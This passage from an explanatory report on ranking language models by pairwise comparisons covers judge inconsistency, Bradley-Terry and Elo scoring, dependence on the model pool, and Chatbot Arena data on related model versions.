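When results were averaged over all the prompts, however, and both orders were shown, none of the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 models formed a cycle. When the team instead drew one order at random for each comparison, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions, random ordering raised the average soft violation between whole models by about a third.

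Soft violations remained even with balanced order. In the earlier example, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Claude 3 Opus was 0.72 instead of the implied 0.68. This gap is about 1.5 standard errors by a rough calculation that assumes the three win rates are independent, so chance could explain this one case.

The more practical finding is that a model's exact rank often changes with the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all of them, and any two rankings put an average of 61% of models in the same place. This test is strict, since two neighbors trading places counts as two changes, and sampling error alone would cause some of those. Still, it shows that an exact rank against one baseline means little when models are close.

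Their remedy was the round robin scored with Bradley-Terry, which agreed slightly better with human rankings. It put 13 of 190 model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 17 for the fixed baseline. Both figures include a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. That correction helped far more than the round robin did, cutting the fixed baseline's wrongly ordered pairs from 35 to 17.

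This is decent evidence that a round robin ranks a varied set of models somewhat better than a single baseline does. But the round robin also used ten times as many pairs of models, 190 instead of 19, so some of the gain may come from more data. The result also doesn't show whether the pool affects the order of two models. The team drew random subsets of the 20 models, and the round robin still agreed better with human votes on average, but average agreement can stay high while particular pairs switch order.

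### Newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are old models by now, and several teams have since tested newer judges. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries of 30 documents, with eight summaries per document. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5.4 mini, to compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Here is how often each judge produced a strict cycle among three texts:

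| Study | Judge | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* (long answers) | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Brocai and Becker (school texts and essays) | All six judges | 0.0% |

The studies differ in their counting rules as well as their judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out sets of three in which the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, which raises its rates. Brocai and Becker treat a verdict that flips when the presentation order is swapped as a tie, and a tie cannot be part of a strict cycle. However, in 3.6% to 29.3% of sets, they found that the judge called two pairs equal but not the third, which also violates transitivity.

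Those violations were a poor guide to how well a judge ranked the texts overall. Gemma-3-4B had by far the most, yet its ranking of the school texts correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, against 0.69 for the much more consistent GPT-5.4 nano. Brocai and Becker explain that most contradictions involve texts of nearly equal quality, where a wrong verdict barely affects the overall ranking. This is more reassuring for someone ranking school texts of very different difficulty than for a team comparing ten similar checkpoints, where nearly every comparison is close.

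Low average cycle rates can also hide large differences between documents. In the study by Gupta and Kumar, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle in judgments of coherence. This share makes cycles seem more common than they are, because eight summaries form 56 sets of three and one cycle is enough for a document to count. But on Mistral's worst document, 17 of the 56 sets were cycles.

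According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced the count of cyclic triples as a measure of a judge's reliability. Eight items can form at most 20 cyclic triples, and coin flips would produce 14 on average, so Mistral's 17 on that document was no better than chance. A team could run the same count on its own prompts to find the ones on which the judge is useless.

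Larger or more recent judges are not always more consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted a set of four answers as intransitive if it contained any violation, including those involving ties. The rate was 11.7% for GPT-4o and 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 20.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 44.6% for a version of that model trained to reason, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning can make judges less consistent.

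Most of these violations came from ties. The team reduced them by adding up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across both orders and picking the most likely outcome, instead of declaring a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. GPT-4o's violation rate fell to 2.8%, so a good part of the measured intransitivity comes from how teams turn a judge's output into verdicts.

Feng and colleagues ran the test closest to a comparison of variants, giving 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict depended on the order of the answers for 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat's for 14%. When all six came from one model, the figures rose to 25% and 44%.

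They also counted how many verdicts would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. Each question had 15 pairs of answers, each judged in both orders, for 30 verdicts. On the harder set, GPT-5-Chat needed 6.7 changes per question. At least 6.5 of these came from pairs whose verdict flipped with the order, since each such pair requires one change. For all 13 judges, less than one change per question remained after excluding these flips. The judges are inconsistent mostly because they cannot reliably separate similar answers, and genuine cycles add little.

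All these tests check for contradictions on single prompts, so they cannot detect the cycle among X, Y and Z above, where the judge would get a perfect consistency score. To find that kind of cycle, a team has to look at the win matrix and then compare win rates across groups of prompts.

### Human judges

Human raters are inconsistent at rates similar to those of language models. Feng and colleagues repeated their test with 20 graduate-level raters on 50 questions. On answers from a single model, the verdict changed with the order of the two answers for 33% of pairs, and a consistent ranking would have required 6.5 changes to the verdicts per question. Order flips account for about 5.0 of those changes, and the remaining 1.5 is more than for any of the language models. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures mix inconsistency within one person with disagreement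 between people.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested whole models, using about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs. It measured the share of variation in log-odds that no set of model strengths could reproduce, which includes soft violations as well as cycles. That share was 4.2%, while random error alone would produce about 2.5%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. The paper attributes such patterns to people paying more attention to some comparisons than others, but acknowledges that averaging over prompts and voters could also produce them.

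Cycles between models occur in Arena data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports one among early open models: RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B, which beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy, which beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B. Another model in the pool beat all the others, so the cycle did not affect first place. The three observed win rates are not enough to tell whether more votes would have broken the cycle.

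### Preference models that allow cycles

Some researchers have replaced Bradley-Terry with models that can represent cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe each answer by several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds that it beats answer j are

a_i b_j − b_i a_j

If b is 1 for every answer, this reduces to a_i − a_j, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If both numbers vary, each answer can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface, and the winner depends on the angle between the two arrows. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, form a cycle. If their length is about 0.89, each answer beats the next one two thirds of the time, as X, Y and Z do.

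On a test made of cyclic preferences, this model was almost always right, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. The team built the cycles by switching the criterion from one comparison to the next, so the test shows that the model can represent cycles but doesn't measure how common they are.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part, points out that a model that scores several qualities separately is still transitive if it adds the scores into one total. Other models avoid this by reading both answers together, but they have to process every pair, which takes a lot of computation when there are many answers.

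Allowing for cycles has so far helped very little in ranking whole models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that statistical models that allow cycles were barely better at predicting held-out votes, although votes between related language models were more lopsided than Bradley-Terry implies.

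## Does fitting Bradley-Terry or Elo scores remove the dependence on the pool?

No, the scores still depend on the pool. When a team compares every pair of models equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models in the same order as their round-robin win rates, even if the Bradley-Terry model fits the data poorly. If adding model C puts B ahead of A in average win rate, it also puts B ahead in the Elo scores. When the team compares some pairs more often than others, the order can depend on how often each pair is compared as well as on the pool.

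### What the fitted scores match

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Write n_ij for the number of comparisons between models i and j, p_ij for i's actual win rate against j, and q_ij for the win rate that the strengths predict, which is 1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))). The quantity to maximize, the log-likelihood, is

the sum over all pairs of n_ij × [p_ij ln q_ij + (1 − p_ij) ln(1 − q_ij)]

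A small increase in s_i raises ln q_ij at the rate 1 − q_ij and lowers ln(1 − q_ij) at the rate q_ij. The pair's term therefore changes at the rate n_ij × [p_ij(1 − q_ij) − (1 − p_ij)q_ij], which simplifies to n_ij(p_ij − q_ij). At the maximum, these rates must add up to zero for every model i:

the sum over opponents j of n_ij p_ij = the sum over opponents j of n_ij q_ij

The left side is the number of comparisons model i won, counting ties as half wins, and the right side is the number of wins expected from the fitted strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this equality the retrodictive criterion because it concerns games already played.

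The condition involves only each model's total, so once the schedule is fixed, the fit uses nothing else about the results, and different win matrices can produce identical scores. In the earlier example, A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 75%. In a second case, A beats B in 45%, A beats C in 70% and B beats C in 65%. A's win rates add up to 1.15 in both cases, B's to 1.20 and C's to 0.65. The fitted scores are therefore the same, although A wins the direct comparison with B in the first case and loses it in the second.

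### Why the order is the round-robin order

Suppose models i and j each meet every third model k the same number of times, n_k. Write W_i for i's total wins. Subtracting j's condition from i's gives

W_i − W_j = n_ij(2q_ij − 1) + the sum over third models k of n_k(q_ik − q_jk)

If i has the higher fitted strength, q_ij is above one half and q_ik is above q_jk for every k, so every term on the right is positive. If j has the higher strength, every term is negative, and if the strengths are equal, every term is zero. The model with more wins therefore has the higher fitted strength. In a full round robin with equal numbers of comparisons, it also has the higher win rate, so fitted strength and win rate rank the models in the same order.

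This argument does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, so it is stronger than the result of Shan and colleagues, which concerned the case where the model fits.

Common refinements don't remove the dependence either. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the usual leaderboard recipe, which counts a tie as half a win, adds a small penalty for extreme strengths and converts the result to Elo points centered on 1500. The penalty adds a term to the equation above with the same sign as s_i − s_j, so the order still follows the wins. The Davidson model adds a parameter for how often ties occur but still gives each model one strength. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that both Bradley-Terry and Davidson can distort rankings by forcing incompatible preferences into a single order.

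### The example in Elo points

With only A and B in the pool, A's 55% win rate puts it 35 Elo points ahead. If we add C and compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores put A 121 points above C and B 133 points above C, so B now leads A by 12 points. These scores predict that B wins 51.7% of its comparisons with A, although A won 55% of them.

Suppose the team compares A with B three times as often as it compares either of them with C, with every win rate unchanged. Per round of comparisons, A now wins 3 × 0.55 + 0.60 = 2.25 and B wins 3 × 0.45 + 0.75 = 2.10. A leads B by 15 Elo points.

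| Comparisons | Leader | Predicted win rate of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | A by 35 points | 55.0% |
| A, B and C, all pairs equally often | B by 12 points | 48.3% |
| A, B and C, with A against B three times as often | A by 15 points | 52.2% |
| A, B, C and D, all pairs equally often | A by 48 points | 56.9% |

The last row adds D from the earlier example, which A beats 90% of the time and B beats 60% of the time. We assume C and D are evenly matched. The result between C and D affects the size of A's lead but can't reverse it.

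A and B get equal scores when the team compares them with each other 1.5 times as often as it compares each of them with C. As the share of direct comparisons grows, A's lead approaches 35 points. If the team never compares A and B directly, B leads by 120 points, because B's odds against C are 3 to 1 and A's are 1.5 to 1. Adding more copies of C to a balanced round robin also moves B's lead toward 120 points.

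### If the model is true, and if it is false

When Bradley-Terry describes the judge's preferences exactly, adding a model or changing the schedule changes the scores only through sampling error. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the fitted strengths approach the true ones under a wide range of uneven schedules. Their upper limit on the error for two models depends partly on what the electrical resistance between them would be if each comparison were a wire. Both the resistance and the limit are lower when many short paths of comparisons connect the two models.

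When the Bradley-Terry model is false, no set of strengths matches all the win rates, so the fit is a compromise between them. Pairs with more comparisons influence the compromise more, and adding a variant adds new win rates to it.

The size of the gap also depends on which fitting method the team chooses. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a least-squares fit to the log-odds when the Bradley-Terry model fails. With equal weights, this fit to the overall win rates of A, B and C puts B ahead by 17 points instead of 12. Neither figure is the true gap, since no true strengths exist in this case.

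An uneven schedule can produce much worse errors. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players numbered from best to worst. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, so player 2 should rank higher. But the schedule includes only four pairs: 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5.

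Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of games. Player 2 beats player 4 in only 70%, and player 4 is almost level with player 5, which implies that player 2 would beat player 5 at odds of 2.4 to one. The true odds are 99 to one, but players 2 and 5 never meet. The fit puts player 3 more than 600 Elo points above player 2. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and computed 90% confidence intervals, the intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart, so the wrong order looked certain.

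Tang and colleagues prove that the fitted order still matches an average win rate when the schedule is uneven only because some models appear more often than others, with opponents drawn independently. That average weights each opponent by how often it appears and counts a model's imaginary game against itself as a tie. The score still depends on the pool, but a reader can tell which average it represents.

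### Uneven sampling on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards are usually far from balanced. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. In early 2025, the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. The site had also quietly cut sampling to almost zero for 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

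If each model had one fixed strength, unequal sampling would make some scores less precise but would not by itself bias them. It can bias them when a model's strength depends on the kind of prompt and the mix of prompts changes. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left the site early has no votes on the newer mix.

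One simulation used four models and two types of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Halfway through 2,000 simulated votes, the mix shifted toward the second task. Retiring one model at that point gave a different final ranking from keeping all four throughout. The researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that retiring a model can change the ranking, but it doesn't measure how much this has affected the real leaderboard.

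An alignment team can avoid most of this by giving every pair the same prompts. But teams often add a new checkpoint late and compare it only with the current favorite, so the fit places it among all the other models based on that one result.

### When judges differ

In alignment training, developers also often fit Bradley-Terry to people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the model learns when those choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who the judge was or which criterion they used.

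They prove that the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count when pairs are drawn uniformly at random and data is unlimited. The proof uses the same condition on total wins, and it holds even if every judge is perfectly consistent, as they were on the 100 prompts that produced the win rates of A, B and C.

They also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the judges' rankings of the pool. As with the 100 prompts, a judge's preference for A over B therefore counts for more when the judge ranks more of the other answers between the two.

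Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. The comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much it matters to them, so answers that leave out the grant get higher fitted scores.

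The missing information can also be the criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and both together. They then tested how often each one preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training:

| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
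|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model still preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the prompts. This is good evidence that one score fitted to mixed verdicts can hide a conflict between criteria, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the Borda count from that of mixing the two datasets.

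If the hidden differences amount to random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the fitted order matches the order of average preference under mild conditions. The distributions probably differ when one variant refuses many prompts and another rarely refuses, because judges' opinions of the first will vary much more.

### Elo scores that update after each game

The older Elo method adds two more sources of variation. After each game, it changes A's score by

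K × (result − predicted chance that A wins)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. B's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K is the step size, often 16 or 32 in chess.

Suppose A and B both start at 1400 with K = 64, and each wins one game. If A wins first, it rises to 1432 and B falls to 1368. A's predicted chance in the second game is then 59%, so A drops about 38 points when it loses and finishes 12 points behind B. If A wins the second game instead, it finishes 12 points ahead. With K = 16, the gap is less than one point.

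In chess, giving recent games more weight makes sense because players improve and decline. A model checkpoint doesn't change, and the order of the comparisons is usually arbitrary. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models and reshuffled their order. When one model won at least 60% of games, the scores were stable. When the win rate was near 50%, which model scored higher could depend on the order, particularly at large step sizes. Averaging the scores over at least 100 random orders made them much steadier.

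A small step size can cause the opposite problem. In another simulation, A beat B in 51% of games and B beat C in 75%, while A never played C. With a step size of K = 1, B was still 20 points ahead of A after averaging over 100 game orders, because the scores had not moved far enough from their starting values. With K = 16, A led by 7 points, almost exactly what a 51% win rate implies.

Most language-model leaderboards now fit all the results at once. *SciArena* (2025), where people vote on answers to scientific questions, follows Chatbot Arena in doing this. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces Elo's sequential updates with a maximum-likelihood fit and also estimates each annotator's reliability. These changes remove the dependence on game order but not on the pool, because each model still has a single strength. Tang and colleagues show that sequential Elo approaches the Bradley-Terry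 fit after enough games with a suitably shrinking step size, so reshuffling the games doesn't remove the dependence on the pool either.

### Comparing the rating methods

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested four ranking methods on two datasets. The methods were Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko, which adds a measure of uncertainty to Elo, and a Markov chain method, in which imaginary walkers move between models and tend to end up at the winners. The balanced dataset, SLAM, had 11 models with 501 to 529 comparisons each. The uneven one, from Chatbot Arena, had 57 models with 954 to 30,416 comparisons each.

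| Method | Correlation with win-rate ranking, balanced | Correlation with win-rate ranking, uneven | Prediction score, balanced | Prediction score, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Elo | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The prediction score is F1, which measures accuracy on held-out comparisons, with 1 being perfect. On the balanced data, three of the methods gave almost the same ranking as plain win rates, and all four predicted about equally well, so a team with a complete round robin gains little from changing the rating method. The methods disagreed more on the uneven data. Elo scored higher than Bradley-Terry there, which is surprising because both use the same formula for the chance of a win. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's lower score to the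 uneven schedule and to overestimates of models that win most of their games.

Tang and colleagues got a less dramatic result on a larger set of 1.49 million Arena votes. Their standard test did not reject the Bradley-Terry model, but a test designed to detect cyclic patterns did (p = 0.001), as did one based on running Elo scores. Yet Elo predicted votes slightly better than a richer model that allows cycles and better than each pair's own past win rate. Its average prediction error was 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 and 0.6619 for those methods and 0.693 for random guessing. Bradley-Terry is thus a good summary for predicting votes across a large, varied pool. But a misfit too small to affect average accuracy can still change the order of two variants a few points apart.

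Some developers prefer TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, because its scores seem steadier, but the size of a score change can't show this on its own. According to *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), adding one model moved DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score from 1963 to 1981 and its TrueSkill score from 492.0 to 489.4. The two systems use different scales, and only differences between models matter in Bradley-Terry, so an 18-point rise in every score would not change how the models compare.

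### What the fit is good for

Bradley-Terry is most useful when some pairs of models have not been compared. A plain average win rate then favors variants that faced weak opponents, so a variant that wins 80% of its comparisons with weak models looks better than one that wins 60% against strong ones. Bradley-Terry adjusts for opponents' strength. Singh and colleagues explain that the scores are finite only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

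The fit also makes it easy to estimate sampling error. A team can resample its prompts with replacement and refit the scores, repeat this 100 times or more, and see how much the scores vary. With 200 independent comparisons per pair, B's 12-point lead over A would have a standard error of about 20 points, so it could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues saw noise of this size when they entered two identical copies of one model in the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

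These intervals describe how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the same evaluation. They don't include the error from using the wrong model, which is why the intervals in the five-player example were misleading.

To look for that error, a team can subtract the predicted win rates from the actual ones. The differences are called residuals. Here they are for the pool of A, B, C and D:

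| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate | Residual, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 56.9% | −1.9 |
| A against C | 60% | 72.5% | −12.5 |
| A against D | 90% | 75.7% | +14.3 |
| B against C | 75% | 66.6% | +8.4 |
| B against D | 60% | 70.2% | −10.2 |
| C against D | 50% | 54.1% | −4.1 |

Each model's residuals add up to zero, apart from rounding, because the fit matches total wins. (B's residual against A is +1.9.) The team therefore has to look at individual pairs rather than each model's average residual. A does much better than predicted against D and much worse against C, while B does the reverse, so the order of A and B depends on how many models like C and how many like D are in the pool.

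Removing D puts B ahead of A, even though the residual for A against B is small. The small residual means only that the errors against C and D happen to offset each other in this pool.

To check whether the residuals are larger than chance would produce, the team can divide each one by its standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of comparisons for that pair. With 200 comparisons per pair, the standard errors are 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The squares of the six ratios add up to about 56. If the model were true and the comparisons independent, the expected total would be about 3, which is the number of pairs minus the number of free strengths.

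For three models, a quicker check is to compare the two possible cycles, which Hamilton and colleagues note must be equally likely under Bradley-Terry. For A, B and C, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.55 × 0.75 × 0.40, or 0.165. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.45 × 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.0675. With 200 comparisons per pair, that difference is too large to be due to chance, although B's lead in Elo points could be.

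Both checks need more pairs than the minimum that links the models. In the five-player example, four pairs determine four free strengths, so the fit reproduces every observed win rate with zero residuals. Comparing players 2 and 3 directly would give the first sign of error.

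## Do comparisons between versions of one model behave differently?

Comparisons between versions of one model differ modestly from comparisons between unrelated models. On Chatbot Arena, the better of two versions wins more often than their Bradley-Terry scores imply, and voters also call more ties between related models. Correcting for this barely changes the order of a large public leaderboard, but most votes there are between unrelated models, and a pool made only of variants has no votes of that kind.

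### Why near-copies are easier to tell apart

Similar options share most of their features, so a choice between them depends on the few that differ. Shubatt and Yang (2024) give an example with phone plans in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*. A plan at $11.00 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is clearly a better deal than one at $10.95 plus $4.45, because the monthly fees are almost the same. A plan at $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte is harder to compare with the $10.95 plan, because it is cheaper only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month. In their model, a comparison gets easier as the difference in value grows relative to the distance between the options' features. Bradley-Terry doesn't include this distance, so it predicts the same win rate for any two pairs with the same gap in strength, regardless of how similar the competitors in each pair are.

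*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes the classic example of this problem, which the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1960. A listener can choose a recording of Debussy's quartet or either of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. He picks Debussy over either Beethoven 60% of the time, and picks each Beethoven over the other half the time. Bradley-Terry fits those three win rates exactly. But if he can choose from all three recordings at once, the fitted strengths imply that he picks Debussy only three times in seven, and so usually picks Beethoven, just because there are two recordings of it. Most people would expect him to still choose Debussy about 60% of the time and split the rest between the two Beethovens.

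The pairwise results can mislead too. Suppose one Beethoven recording has slightly cleaner sound. The listener might choose it over the other almost every time, but it would do hardly any better against Debussy, because that choice depends on which composer he feels like hearing. The results against Debussy imply that the two Beethoven recordings are nearly equal in strength, while the direct comparison implies that one is much stronger.

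*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyzes a snack experiment with a similar result. People chose KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, KitKat should beat M&M's about 53% of the time, but it won 84%. Si shows that differences in taste are enough to explain this, even if everyone has a fixed ranking. For example, about 60% of people could like chocolate best and the rest fruit snacks, with most people in both groups preferring KitKat to M&M's.

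A model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 covers both kinds of explanation. An option's appeal in any one comparison is its strength plus a random amount, which stands for whatever varies from one comparison to the next, such as the prompt or the voter's taste. Two versions of a model probably do well on the same prompts and please the same voters. Their random amounts then rise and fall together, and mostly cancel when the versions meet. If the noise follows a normal curve, the chance that i beats j is

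Φ((s_i − s_j) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

Here σ is the size of the noise, ρ is the correlation between the two models' noise, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If i is stronger than j by 0.2σ, it beats j 56% of the time when their noise is uncorrelated and 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.9. A prediction based on their results against unrelated models would be 56% in both cases.

### The test on Arena votes

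Bakshi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs by relation, based on public names and model cards. Two dated releases of GPT-4 count as versions of one model, and Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B as sizes of one generation. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores with one extra number, k, for each relation:

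log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A k above 1 means that votes are more lopsided than the gap in scores implies. Sorting the pairs in advance matters, because a separate k for every pair could fit almost any result. The main analysis drops ties and uses pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, which leaves 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. The last column comes from a smaller release of about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models, cast in 2025:

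| Relation | Pairs in main data | k, main data | 95% interval | k, 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

At a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and a predicted 70% becomes 76%. Votes between versions can still be close because related models tend to have similar scores, but they are less close than those scores predict.

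Llama 3 is the clearest single case. The 70B model beat the 8B model in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Sampling error on that many votes is only about half a percentage point.

The 2025 data are weaker evidence. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but none is convincing alone. They are consistent with the earlier multipliers, and combining the two releases gives 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12.

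Arena often samples a new model heavily just after launch, so Bakshi and colleagues checked whether timing could explain the result. Giving each model a separate score every week left the multipliers almost unchanged, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching around the same time doesn't produce the effect.

The pattern did not clearly appear in an older set of 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Two summaries from the same model are about as closely related as answers can be. Their multiplier was 1.17 in the full data, but only 1.02 and 1.08 when the team analyzed the two parts of the data separately. Pairs of model-written summaries that were more alike also got less decisive verdicts, the opposite of the Arena result. This set differs from the Arena data in many ways, since its summarizers date from 2020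 and its raters were trained contractors, but the effect may not be universal.

### More ties, and why their treatment matters

Arena voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% of votes between sizes of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Related models tend to have closer scores, which makes ties more likely, but most of the gap remained among pairs with similarly close scores. Voters who see two nearly identical answers often have no reason to prefer either. When there is a visible difference, voters tend to agree on which answer is better.

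The size of the effect therefore depends on how the analysis treats ties:

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | One lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Model them as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Count each as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Counting a tie as half a win pulls the win rate toward 50%, especially for pairs that tie often. A model that wins 60% of its decisive votes has a win rate of 56.5% if 35% of all votes are ties, and 55.6% if 44% are. The extra ties between versions of one model therefore partly hide how much more one-sided their decisive votes are.

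Round-robin win rates usually count ties as half wins, so 1.19 is the more relevant figure for comparisons between versions. It changes a predicted win rate of 55% to 56%, and one of 70% to 73%.

### Similar wording

If near-copies are easier to tell apart because their answers are alike, the effect should grow as the answers become more similar. Bakshi and colleagues measured how similar each pair's answers were in wording, formatting and meaning. Answers from versions of one model were 2.4 to 3 standard deviations more similar in wording than those of the average pair.

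In the 2025 data, each standard deviation increase in similarity of wording was associated with a 12% higher multiplier. Once the analysis included wording, knowing whether two models were related added almost nothing. In a set of votes from 2024, the increase was 8%, similarity of formatting predicted decisiveness slightly better than similarity of wording, and knowing whether two models were related still added information. In both sets, similarity of meaning predicted decisiveness less well than wording or formatting did.

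These are correlations, and models from one family write alike for many reasons. But the correlations fit the idea that voters judge nearly identical models by their visible differences.

### Adding a third answer

Debreu's example involves choosing from three options, but Arena shows only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues ran an experiment with language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts. Four judges from different labs then picked the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments in total.

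Judges in the experiment chose from two kinds of menu. One contained an answer each from a model, its close relative and an outsider. The other replaced the relative with an unrelated model of similar strength. If the judges' choices followed fixed strengths, the odds of picking the outsider over the original model would be the same for both menus. If the relative took votes mostly from the original model, those odds would be higher when the relative was present.

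The odds were about 10% higher (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16). In Debreu's example, the second Beethoven recording takes votes only from the first, which doubles Debussy's odds against the first recording. The judges therefore showed a weak version of the same effect.

Much of the shift seems to come from averaging over prompts. When the team compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Related models also tended to do well on the same prompts, which is the correlated noise in Thurstone's model. The correlation was 0.35 for versions of one model and 0.09 for unrelated models.

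The judges' choices between two answers are closer to what an alignment team collects. For pairs of versions of one model, the multipliers ranged from 1.15 to 1.49 across judges, much like those for human voters. For pairs of sizes, they ranged from 0.91 to 1.52, so some judges showed no effect. The experiment included only two pairs of each kind.

### Why the leaderboard barely changes

Correcting the Arena scores for family relations moved the average model by 2.2 Elo points and no model by more than 8. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores. Multiplying the gap between two models also doesn't change which one is ahead.

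In the 2025 data, a correction based on the similarity of answers moved some models by up to 21 points. Models whose answers were unlike the other models' moved the most.

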